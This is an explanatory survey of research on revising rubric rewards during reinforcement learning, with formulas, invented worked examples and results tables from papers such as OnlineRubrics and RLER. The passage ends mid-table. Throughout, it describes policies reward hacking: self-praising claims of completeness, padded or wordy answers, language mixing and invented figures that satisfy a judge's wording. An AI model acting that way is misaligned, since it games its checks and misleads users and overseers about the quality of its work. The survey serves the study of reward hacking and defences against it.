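# Revising rubric rewards during reinforcement learning to close exploits

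## How a fixed rubric reward comes to be exploited

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it write many answers, scoring them, and making the better-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can score answers by checking the final result or running the code. No such check exists for medical advice or a summary of a research field, so for such tasks developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a second language model checks against each answer. But a model trained for long enough on a fixed rubric tends to learn ways to satisfy its wording without improving the answer. Since October 2025, several research groups have tried changing the rubric during training by adding, rewriting or removing criteria in response to what the model has started to do. Much of their evidence comes from models with about 8 billion parameters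 or fewer.

### From a list of criteria to a training signal

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing what a model writes. A judge should be able to check each criterion on its own. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from finance: "States shocking basis causes nonlinear effects in margin calls". Every criterion has a weight for its importance, and criteria that describe faults have negative weights. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), whose method later papers treat as standard, a language model works from a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. This list is called a static rubric because it stays the same throughout training.

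The model in training is called the policy, and each response it samples is a rollout. A judge, usually another language model, reads a rollout and marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. A response that meets every positive criterion and shows none of the listed faults scores 1. Details differ between papers. For example, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) divides by the sum of absolute weights and gives credit for each listed fault that a response avoids.

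Most of this work trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ rollouts, the judge scores them all, and the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

An update then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the effect. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy, and an optional penalty keeps the policy near a reference model. Subtracting the group's mean reward leaves only the differences within the group, so adding 0.2 to every reward changes nothing. If all rollouts score the same, the rewards give no training signal.

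In an invented example, a prompt has five criteria, each of weight 1, and four rollouts. Rollout A opens with a claim that it has covered every point the user could want, and the judge marks all five criteria as met. The other three contain no such claim, and the judge marks a criterion as met only when they meet it.

| Rollout | What it does | Criteria marked as met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
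| A | Announces that it has covered everything | 5 | 1.0 | +1.51 |
| B | Covers four points | 4 | 0.8 | +0.30 |
| C | Covers three points | 3 | 0.6 | −0.90 |
| D | Covers three points | 3 | 0.6 | −0.90 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.166. Its divisor is the number of rollouts, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models. Dividing by one fewer would shrink the advantages slightly without changing their signs.

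The update reinforces B, the best honest answer, only a fifth as strongly as A, and it makes C and D less likely although nothing is wrong with either. The next batch will therefore contain more announcements. If all four rollouts eventually open with one and score 1.0, every advantage is zero and the reward can no longer correct the habit. Rezaei and colleagues mention that this kind of self-praise had already been seen in earlier rubric training.

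### Why the cheap points go first

The policy in the example had to find its trick by chance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains why training favours such tricks over real improvement. If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so each criterion counts by its fixed weight, however hard it is to meet. In a medical rubric with equal weights, correctly deciding whether a patient needs emergency care adds as much reward as reminding them to drink water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, while the reminder is very easy for it to produce.

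Before any training, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer could lose its central advice, gain a technical term and still score higher. Adding a needless high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3. The changes from the deletion and the needless test were both within the roughly one point that a harmless paraphrase produced.

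Training then went the way the edits suggested. The policy, Qwen3-4B (an open model with 4 billion parameters), trained for 300 GRPO steps with Doubao-mini as the judge. Its score on rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria held out from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both, so the scores are not clinicians' judgments. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

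### Three kinds of fault

A rubric score is a proxy reward, a number that training optimizes in place of a quality that nobody can measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the score while the quality stays the same or falls, and an exploit is a particular behaviour that does this. In *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a rollout hacks the rubric when it scores about as well as a vetted good answer but is actually much worse. The gap between score and quality can come from the wording of a criterion, a missing criterion, or the judge.

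A response can satisfy the wording of a flawed criterion without doing what the user wanted. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the criterion required only that the output be a script, and the policy returned Python code. A judge that marks this as met has read the criterion correctly, so the fault is in the criterion's wording.

When a rubric is missing a criterion, the listed criteria may all be sound, but a response can still be bad in a way that none of them covers. Li and colleagues describe an Arabic prompt whose rubric covered content but not language, and the policy answered in a mixture of Arabic, Chinese characters and stray symbols. Rezaei and colleagues give a milder case, in which a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide and the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction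 is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful, and another adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility. Both get full marks because the criterion covers neither the useful addition nor the irrelevant one.

Most rubrics are probably missing criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can list the facts that a good answer contains, but there is no obvious limit to the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

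Third, the judge may give credit for something the response doesn't contain. Mahmoud and colleagues collected cases in which the training judge marked a criterion as met but three stronger models all rejected it. The judge's recurring mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement, inferring a claim the response never made, and accepting a response on the right topic when the criterion asked for a specific statement.

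Editing the rubric can address the first two faults directly. An editor can reword a flawed criterion to close its loophole ("a sports broadcast script, not a programming script") or add a missing one. Editing helps only a little when the judge is lenient. An editor can split a two-part criterion or require the response to state a claim outright, but the same judge can misread the new text too.

Improving the judge also has a limit, because a strong judge can still apply a flawed rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two training judges, then asked three frontier models to compare the result with the untrained model. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's responses had become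 more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and far wordier. Compute limits allowed only one training run per configuration, and the researchers note that the link to the one-sided rubric is a correlation. Still, a weak judge is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the same three models made both comparisons.

Real exploits can be hard to attribute to either the judge or the rubric. Rollout A could count as a judge's error, because the judge credited an announcement as if it were content. It could equally count as a missing criterion, because no rubric item penalized empty claims of completeness. A revision method can change only the rubric, by adding such an item, and this works only if the judge applies it.

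Some of the damage also comes from adding up the marks rather than from any single criterion, because easy points can make up for a missed essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grouped the same medical criteria, without rewording them, and required all the criteria in a group to be met together. This recovered about a third of the lost quality.

### Why a rubric that worked at the start fails later

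People often check a rubric on sample answers before they use it, and it may rank them well, but that check covers only the kinds of answer the starting model writes. Suppose that, among those answers, the ones that name a study usually discuss the evidence properly. A criterion that asks for a named study will then pick out good answers. Once training rewards naming a study, the policy starts to name studies without discussing the evidence. The rubric's writer never saw answers like these, and the unchanged criterion no longer picks out good ones.

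Policies exploited fixed rewards before rubrics were used as rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against learned proxy reward models and used a larger model's scores in place of true human preference. As optimization continued, the larger model's scores rose at first and then fell. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to responses drifting away from the proxies' training data.

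Li and colleagues show with an idealized update rule how a fixed error builds up. Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of a response by $\exp(\eta r)$, where $r$ is its reward and $\eta$ the step size, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, after $T$ steps with a fixed rubric,

$$\log\frac{\pi_T(A)}{\pi_T(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + T\,\eta\,(R_A - R_B)$$

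where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The reward gap splits into a true difference in quality and an error in the rubric, and when the error is the larger of the two and favours A, it pushes the same way at every step. In the four-rollout example the gap is 0.2. If the starting policy writes A a hundred times less often than B, and $\eta$ is 1, A becomes the more common answer after 24 steps. The step size is arbitrary and GRPO is noisier than this, but the arithmetic explains how an exploit too rare to appear in any check beforehand can dominate later.

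Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, recorded the rise and fall with an actual rubric reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics for 600 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a set of medical prompts with physician-written rubrics. Both scores rose at first, but around step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. If the stronger judge were merely harsher, its scores would have been lower throughout but would still have kept rising. However, judging errors that grow as the policy changes could also produce the decline, and the researchers concede that the two curves alone cannot rule this out.

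Yang and colleagues attribute the exploitation to how little the rubrics vary. Many criteria are stock phrases that recur across prompts, such as "well-organized", so a policy that learns to open with a tidy bulleted summary earns that point wherever the criterion appears.

General precautions written into a rubric before training seem to delay exploitation. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base for 300 steps on a static rubric, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and compared the policy's answers with GPT-4.1's. The policy's win rate peaked near step 100 and then fell. When they added two generic criteria against hacking before training, the decline began at about step 220.

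### Revising the rubric online

If the policy's answers change during training, researchers can revise the reward in response. *DeepSeekMath* already did a version of this by periodically retraining a learned reward model on the policy's newer outputs. A rubric is easier to update, since editing a line of text can replace a round of retraining.

Online revision means changing the rubric during training, based on evidence from current rollouts. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in a rubric before reinforcement learning begins. Li and colleagues argue that early repair cannot be enough, because the policy's answers shift in ways that are hard to predict, but the two approaches can be combined. Yang and colleagues' own remedy, which ignores a random subset of the criteria at each step, is not online revision either, because it leaves the rubric's text unchanged and doesn't use rollouts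 to choose which criteria to ignore.

A rubric written for each prompt, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, is still static if nobody revises it afterwards. Other systems write a new rubric for each comparison. OpenRS, for example, builds one for every pair of responses, according to *HarnessRL* (2026). This differs from online revision, which edits an existing rubric, because a rubric written from scratch has no earlier version to correct.

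The methods differ in what they compare and in what they are allowed to change, but they share a loop:

1. The policy samples a group of rollouts for a prompt.
2. The judge marks them against the current rubric, which gives each a reward.
3. A language model looks for a fault, usually by comparing responses. It may set a rollout beside one from an older version of the policy, or the top-scoring rollout beside a vetted answer.
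4. The rubric writer, often the same model, adds, rewrites or removes criteria.
5. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages and updates the policy, whose next rollouts may contain something new.

Methods differ in when a revised rubric takes effect. Rezaei and colleagues write the new criteria before they compute rewards, so an edit affects the same update. Li and colleagues report that, in their runs, a revised rubric takes effect when its prompt next comes up. With 9,000 prompts in batches of 96, that is about 94 steps later, so the current update still reinforces the rollouts that revealed the exploit.

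## Adding criteria by comparing pairs of responses

OnlineRubrics, which Rezaei and colleagues posted in October 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds new criteria without changing existing ones. This suits a rubric that lacks a criterion it needs. If an existing criterion has a loophole, Li and colleagues would rewrite that criterion, but OnlineRubrics can at best add a new criterion that outweighs the loophole.

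### The procedure

Training starts from a rubric that people or a language model wrote in advance. At each step, every prompt in the batch goes through the same sequence:

1. The current policy and a second model, the control policy, each write responses to the prompt. The control is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
2. A rubric writer, OpenAI's o3-mini, reads eight pairs, each with one response from the policy and one from the control. For each pair it lists differences that the existing rubric misses and turns them into weighted criteria.
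3. A second prompt merges overlapping criteria, which leaves about eight.
4. The judge marks the policy's rollouts against the old and new criteria together.
5. GRPO updates the policy.

The rubric writer must base each criterion on something in one of the two responses, not on its own knowledge. Its instructions are to identify what makes one response better than the other and to look for signs of reward hacking, such as abrupt switches of language.

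Every new weight must be positive, so the writer has to phrase a fault as something to avoid. Under GRPO, this has the same effect as giving the fault a negative weight. Let $x$ be 1 if a rollout shows the fault and 0 if not. A negative criterion of weight $-w$ contributes $-wx$, and "avoids the fault" with weight $+w$ contributes $w(1-x) = w - wx$. The extra $w$ is the same for every rollout in the group, so subtracting the group mean cancels it. The larger total of positive weights rescales all the rewards equally, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that scaling.

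The size of the weight does matter. In the four-rollout example from the previous section, rollout A got full marks by announcing that it had covered everything. Suppose the rubric writer compares A with a plainer response and adds "does not announce its own completeness", and the judge applies this correctly. The advantages then depend on the new weight as follows, where each old criterion has weight 1:

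| Weight of the new criterion | A (announces) | B (best honest answer) | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not added) | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0.00 |

At weight 1, the update still reinforces the announcement as strongly as the best honest answer. The writer sets the weight by judging the criterion's importance relative to the existing ones, without access to the number of marks the exploit earns. It can therefore identify the right fault and still penalize it too lightly.

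In the published algorithm, new criteria last for one step. The next time the prompt comes up, the rubric writer starts with no added criteria and compares fresh pairs of responses. The reimplementation in *EvoRubrics* (2026) instead adds new criteria to a growing pool, which later methods have to prune. Starting afresh keeps the rubric short, but if an exploit fades and then returns, the rubric writer has to find it again. Starting afresh also takes many calls to the rubric writer. With 1,500 prompts, three passes and eight pairs per prompt in each pass, one training run needs 36,000 comparisons before any merging.

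### What a pair shows that a single response doesn't

Rezaei and colleagues found that language models come up with new criteria more easily by comparing two responses than by looking at one. Their limewater example suggests why. The two answers differ only in their closing remarks, one about the reaction being specific to carbon dioxide and the other about solubility. Comparing the answers directs a model to those remarks, whereas a model that reads only the first answer could write criteria about the bubbling, the milkiness or the calcium carbonate, which couldn't separate the answers because both mention all three.

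However, a difference between two answers isn't necessarily an improvement. The remark that Rezaei and colleagues present as worth rewarding is false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A criterion based on it would reward the policy for repeating a chemical error.

The choice of control policy determines which differences can appear between paired responses. One update changes a model very little, so comparing the current policy with the previous step's policy is nearly the same as comparing two samples from one model. If 99% of the policy's responses contain an exploit, only about 2% of such pairs will have it in exactly one response, and eight pairs have about a 15% chance of including at least one such pair. If the control were the starting model, and that model rarely used the exploit, almost every pair would show the difference.

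Finding the exploit that late would not help much, though. A new criterion changes the advantages only if some rollouts in a group meet it and others don't. When 99% of rollouts contain the exploit, a group of 16 has only about a 15% chance of including at least one without it. Both controls therefore work best while an exploit is still spreading.

### A bound on the error from missing criteria

Rezaei and colleagues give a formal reason for adding criteria, which they call Proposition 1. Suppose the true reward $U$ is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria. The rubric contains some of them, the explicit set $E$, and lacks the others, the implicit set $I$. The rubric's reward $R$ is the part of the sum that comes from $E$, so the missing part is

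$$Y = U - R = \sum_{k\in I} w_k s_k$$

with $w_k$ and $s_k$ as in the reward formula. Let $h = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\mid x)$ be the direction in parameter space that makes response $o$ to prompt $x$ more likely. Statisticians call $h$ the score function, though it has nothing to do with rubric scores. Training on the true reward would follow the gradient $g_U = \mathbb{E}[hU]$, while training on the rubric follows $g_R = \mathbb{E}[hR]$. The distance between them satisfies

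$$\lVert g_U - g_R\rVert = \lVert \mathbb{E}[hY]\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Y^2]} \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert^2}\,\sum_{k\in I}|w_k|$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because each $s_k$ is 0 or 1, so $Y$ cannot exceed the total absolute weight of the missing criteria. Moving a true criterion from $I$ to $E$ shrinks that total and lowers the bound.

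The full proof also subtracts the average of $Y$ first, which changes nothing because $h$ averages to zero. This step shows that a missing criterion can distort the gradient only if some responses meet it and others don't. Comparing responses can reveal these criteria.

The result depends on the added criterion being a true one with the right weight. The limewater case shows what happens otherwise. Suppose a policy writes the answer with the false remark half the time and the other answer half the time, and training can adjust only the log-odds of the first answer. The gradient is then a quarter of the reward difference between the two answers. Suppose also that the only missing true criterion is "makes no false claim", with weight 2, but the rubric writer adds "states that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide", with weight 4.

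| Reward | First answer minus second | Gradient | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Original rubric | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| With the false criterion added | +4 | +1.0 | 1.5 |

The original rubric neither rewarded nor penalized the false remark, but the revised one trains the policy to make it, and the error has tripled. In this example $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert^2}$ is 0.5 and the missing weight is 2, so the proposition's bound is 1.0, and the revised rubric violates it. A bound that holds in general must use the sum of the missing weight, the weight of every spurious criterion, and every error in a weight. Adding criteria lowers that bound only when they add more true weight than false weight.

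Adding a true criterion can increase the error even though it lowers the bound. Suppose a rubric lacks a reward of 1 for a useful caveat and a penalty of 1 for excess length, and every answer with the caveat is also too long. The two omissions cancel out, so the gradient is correct. If the rubric writer adds only the reward for the caveat, the missing weight falls from 2 to 1, but the policy now earns an extra point for answers that are no better overall.

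The proposition also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that quality is a sum of separate marks. The second assumption can fail, since a single dangerous sentence can ruin an otherwise good medical answer. Rezaei and colleagues claim only that their method is a step towards a tighter bound, not that it recovers the complete list of criteria.

*RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,147 response pairs with expert-written rubrics, found that even the strongest models struggled to write valid criteria by themselves and did much worse than people. This finding applies only loosely to OnlineRubrics, because the benchmark's experts worked strictly from the instructions, whereas o3-mini can look at two responses. Still, OnlineRubrics does not test new criteria before adding them to the reward. By contrast, *Rubrics on Trial* (Haocheng Yang, Licheng Pan and colleagues, 2026) revises rubrics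 using evidence from synthetic response pairs.

### What the experiments found

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for three passes over each of two datasets, with 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The Generalist set has 1,500 training prompts from real users, with about 10 human-written criteria each, so adding eight criteria nearly doubles a typical rubric. The Expert set has 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with about 18 criteria each.

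Besides a static human-written rubric, they tried four alternatives. In one run, o3-mini rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric, and another run used a static rubric that o3-mini wrote. The other two runs extended the human-written rubric, one with a fixed set of general requirements and the other with criteria that o3-mini drew from single responses.

After training on the Generalist set, the results were:

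| Reward used in training | Held-out rubric score | Held-out win rate | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Overall rating, no rubric | 58.8 | 51.3 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| o3-mini's static rubric | 58.8 | 52.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Human-written static rubric | 61.0 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
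| Human-written + general requirements | 59.4 | 59.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human-written + single-response criteria | 62.9 | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | 62.7 | 67.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous step as control | 63.2 | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are public tests in which a language model picks the better of two answers. For the held-out win rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each answer with the starting model's in both orders, and an answer won only if Gemini picked it both times. This rule is probably why the starting model wins only 39% of comparisons with itself.

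After training on the Expert set, the public tests were GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems:

| Reward used in training | Held-out rubric score | Held-out win rate | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.6 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| Overall rating, no rubric | 36.7 | 44.0 | 34.5 | 79.1 |
| o3-mini's static rubric | 37.1 | 46.4 | 36.6 | 79.2 |
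| Human-written static rubric | 39.2 | 51.8 | 36.2 | 79.9 |
| Human-written + general requirements | 39.7 | 53.3 | 36.6 | 80.1 |
| Human-written + single-response criteria | 40.9 | 57.1 | 33.6 | 78.3 |
| OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | 41.4 | 61.0 | 37.6 | 80.0 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous step as control | 41.5 | 56.5 | 38.1 | 80.5 |

Both versions of OnlineRubrics beat the static human-written rubric on all nine measures. The held-out rubrics contain none of the added criteria, so the method gets no credit for satisfying its own additions. However, the training judge also scores answers on the held-out rubrics, so answers that exploit that judge could score well. The win rates are better evidence because a different model judges them.

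The gains vary widely. The largest is in the Expert win rate, which rises from 51.8 to 61.0 with the starting model as control. The largest gain on a public test is on AlpacaEval, where the win rate rises from 46.4 to 55.0 with the previous step as control. (In their text, Rezaei and colleagues attribute the 55.0 to the starting-model control, which scored 54.0.) After correction for length, that 8.6-point gain shrinks to 2.4 points, so much of it probably reflects longer answers. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, the best gain over the human-written rubric is about four questions. Rezaei and colleagues report no error margins, and a rival group later obtained weaker results with the method.

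The previous-step control did better than the starting model on seven of the nine measures, mostly by a point or less, and was clearly worse only on the Expert win rate. The control can hardly detect an exploit that the policy already uses in almost all its responses, so catching such exploits probably contributed little to these scores.

OnlineRubrics is well ahead of the version with single-response criteria on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but on the Expert win rate the single-response version scored 57.1, slightly above the previous-step control's 56.5. The single responses also came from the starting model, so the rubric writer in that run was never given responses from the policy during training. OnlineRubrics may therefore have done better because it compares pairs, because it uses current responses, or both. No run used criteria written from pairs once, before training, which would have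 shown how much the online part adds.

### How many of the new criteria target exploits

Rezaei and colleagues had a language model compare the original rubrics with those from the last pass to see what the rubric writer had added, then grouped the changes into themes. The most common was transparency and reproducibility. Practicality and real-world feasibility made up 8.33%, clear organization 6.58%, causal reasoning 6.23% and the handling of uncertainty 5.04%. Only one of the ten most common themes, "Holistic Evaluation & Anti-Gaming" (7.69%), concerned exploits. One example is "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", which might stop a policy from padding its lists but could equally be ordinary writing advice.

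That share is small considering that the rubric writer is instructed to look for signs of reward hacking. It may exclude some criteria that close an exploit without mentioning one. For example, criteria that require verifiable evidence (5.46%) could penalize a policy that makes up support for its claims. But most of the themes concern the general quality of answers and would make sense even for a policy that had never exploited anything.

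In one printed example, a user asks for an economical way to make a particular hydrocarbon from glyoxal, and for the hazards. Experts had written 20 criteria, including penalties for specific chemical errors such as an impossible structure. With the starting model as control, o3-mini added 13 more. One requires the answer to keep to a single language, which probably targets an exploit. Others require purification steps, reaction monitoring, scale-up advice, an alternative route or a concise response. Two largely repeat the experts' criteria on the use of glyoxal and on chemical names.

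The criteria o3-mini added carry 43 points of positive weight and the experts' carry 51, so the additions account for nearly half of the points available for this prompt. They are also looser than the experts' criteria. The experts' guidelines require each criterion to test one thing, but one added criterion requires "specific, precise, and quantitatively justified reaction details" and lists yields, temperatures and reaction times. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often give credit when a response meets only half of a two-part requirement. A 7-billion-parameter policy could also meet this criterion with invented numbers, so an addition meant to raise the standard can create a new exploit.

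For the previous-step control, the paper shows the same glyoxal question with criteria about a protein that protects neurons. This is most likely a mistake in preparing the figure. If the criteria were also mixed up during training, some answers would have been rewarded for meeting another question's criteria.

Rezaei and colleagues don't report how often any exploit, including self-praise, occurred with either a static rubric or their own. The results are good evidence that adding criteria improved a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, but they don't show that this made exploits rarer.

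### Writing criteria for a single comparison

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of comparing responses further by writing new criteria for each pair instead of keeping a list for each prompt. Its method, OpenRS, gives an unmodified judge a meta-rubric, which is a set of guidelines on how to write criteria and which failures are unacceptable. The judge lists the differences in meaning between the two responses and writes weighted criteria to fit them. It then compares the responses on each criterion, from −2 (clearly worse) to +2 (clearly better), and the reward is the weighted average of these scores. Tasks with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, add a separate term. *EvoRS* (2026) reimplements this design as a baseline that keeps no rubric from one comparison to the next.

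Comparing every pair in a group of 16 rollouts would take 120 comparisons. OpenRS instead picks one rollout at random and compares the other 15 with it.

Jia and colleagues also tested more directly than Rezaei and colleagues whether seeing both responses helps. On RewardBench v2, which measures how often a judge picks the better answer, their system scored 90.7 with Qwen3-235B as the judge. It scored 88.9 without the step that lists differences, and 86.2 when the judge wrote its criteria from the prompt alone. These figures measure accuracy on fixed pairs of answers, and a policy in training might still learn to exploit the system.

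In the OpenRS training experiment, a 235-billion-parameter policy averaged 71.3 over five benchmarks with OpenRS, 69.4 when responses were scored one at a time under the same meta-rubric, and 68.4 when a conventional reward model supplied a single learned score. JudgeMark-v2 accounts for 2.1 of the 2.9 points gained over the reward model, and the policy did slightly worse on EQ-Bench. The experiment covers one policy and does not compare OpenRS with a static rubric for each prompt or with OnlineRubrics.

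Comparing two rollouts cannot reveal an exploit that every rollout shares, so OpenRS has the same limitation as OnlineRubrics with the previous step as control. It can penalize such an exploit only through the checkable requirements. The meta-rubric can include warnings about known failures, but Jia and colleagues refine it before training and then leave it fixed, so the judge cannot use what it notices in one comparison when it makes the next.

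## Keeping a limited set of criteria that separate responses

OnlineRubrics discards its added criteria after one step, while a pool that keeps every addition grows with each pass over the data. Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER) instead keeps a handful of added criteria for each prompt and drops the rest. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) introduced the method in *DR Tulu* and used it to train DR Tulu-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that does deep research, which means it searches the web and scientific papers and then writes a long answer with citations.

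### Permanent and active criteria

In RLER, each prompt has a permanent set of criteria and an active set. The permanent criteria come from a search that uses the prompt as its query. Before training, a rubric writer reads the results and lists at least five things a good answer must contain. About 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 training prompts come from *Rubrics as Rewards* and keep their original rubrics instead.

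The active set starts empty. Algorithm 1 in the paper then repeats these steps for every prompt in a batch:

1. The policy writes eight responses, searching as it goes.
2. The rubric writer, GPT-4.1, reads all eight responses together, along with the search results behind them and the existing criteria. It proposes new positive and negative criteria, which join the active set.
3. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, marks each final answer against the permanent and active criteria. It can give 0, a half or 1.
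4. GRPO updates the policy. Small extra rewards for correct formatting, for searching and for accurate citations count alongside the rubric.
5. The program calculates the standard deviation of the eight marks on each active criterion. It deletes every criterion with a standard deviation of zero, then keeps the five with the highest values.

The rubric writer runs before the judge, so a new criterion affects the update from the rollouts that prompted it, even if step 5 then deletes the criterion. The permanent criteria never change, so RLER, like OnlineRubrics, can't reword one that has a loophole.

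The main training run took 4,000 steps of 32 prompts each, or about 14.5 passes over the data. Each prompt came up roughly every 276 steps, so its active set changed only 14 or 15 times.

### What the rubric writer may add

RLER calls the rubric writer only once per prompt, while OnlineRubrics makes eight comparisons, but RLER's single call has a much longer input. Each rollout can run to about 16,000 tokens, so eight can total about 131,000, and the rubric writer could easily miss a fault in one response. All eight responses also come from the same policy, so the rubric writer can't compare them with an older model's responses.

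The rubric writer may propose one to five criteria, or none if the existing ones cover what matters. It must not write "mirror" criteria, such as a reward for clear explanations and a penalty for unclear ones. Under GRPO, such a pair would mostly double the weight of a single quality.

The "Conservative Negative Rubrics" section of the instructions limits the penalties. A negative criterion must describe a clear failure, not the absence of something excellent, and the writer should concentrate on active mistakes, such as the prompt's example of confusing correlation with causation. The limit is there because a response loses marks for any one of the listed faults, so a vague criterion such as "lacks depth" could penalize nearly every answer. A narrow criterion also gives the judge something definite to look for.

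RLER's writer must output a description and a short title for each criterion, but no weight. It therefore can't assign a wrong weight, as the writer in OnlineRubrics can, but it also can't mark one fault as far more serious than another.

The instructions require every criterion to distinguish between the responses the writer has been given. Excluding criteria that apply equally to all of them loses nothing in the current update, but it means the writer should not add criteria against an exploit that appears in all eight responses or a fault that none of them shows.

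### Why drop criteria that no longer separate the rollouts

GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group, so deleting an active criterion that all eight rollouts meet would not change how the rubric ranks them.

Keeping a criterion takes money and time, because the judge checks one response against one criterion per call, and each prompt has eight rollouts. A prompt with five permanent criteria, five active ones and five new proposals therefore needs 120 calls. If the rubric writer proposed five criteria on each visit and RLER deleted none, the fourteenth visit would need 600. Pruning keeps the number flat however long training lasts. This was a practical concern for Shao and colleagues, whose main run lasted 70 days and used about 27,000 GPU hours, and whose pace was set by rate limits on outside services.

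Ranking the surviving criteria by standard deviation favours those that currently spread the rewards most. A criterion that half the rollouts meet helps keep their rewards from being identical and gives the policy both good and bad cases to learn from. As the policy improves, criteria it always meets drop out and leave room for others it meets only sometimes.

Standard deviation measures only how far apart the marks are, though, so it is just as high when a criterion favours the worse responses, and it can also be high because the judge is inconsistent. If a criterion is so vague that the judge marks it more or less at random, its standard deviation over eight rollouts averages about 0.46, which would usually rank it above a sound criterion that separates two rollouts from the other six.

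### How pruning can delete a guard that works

The rule has a more specific weakness when used to close exploits. The following analysis is based on the published rule and is not a finding that Shao and colleagues report.

Call a negative criterion that penalizes an exploit a guard. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the judge marks each criterion yes or no and all the weights are the same size. If a fault appears in $k$ of eight rollouts, the standard deviation of the marks is

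$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k}{8}\left(1-\frac{k}{8}\right)}$$

This is 0.50 when four rollouts show the fault, 0.33 when one does and 0 when none does. In an invented example, a policy has written eight surveys of a research field, and the active set holds seven criteria:

| Criterion | Rollouts it applies to | Standard deviation | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a short summary | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | Kept |
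| Compares the main methods in a table | 3 of 8 | 0.48 | Kept |
| Spells out abbreviations | 5 of 8 | 0.48 | Kept |
| Ends with open questions | 6 of 8 | 0.43 | Kept |
| Groups papers by approach | 2 of 8 | 0.43 | Kept |
| Fault: invents an experimental result | 1 of 8 | 0.33 | Deleted |
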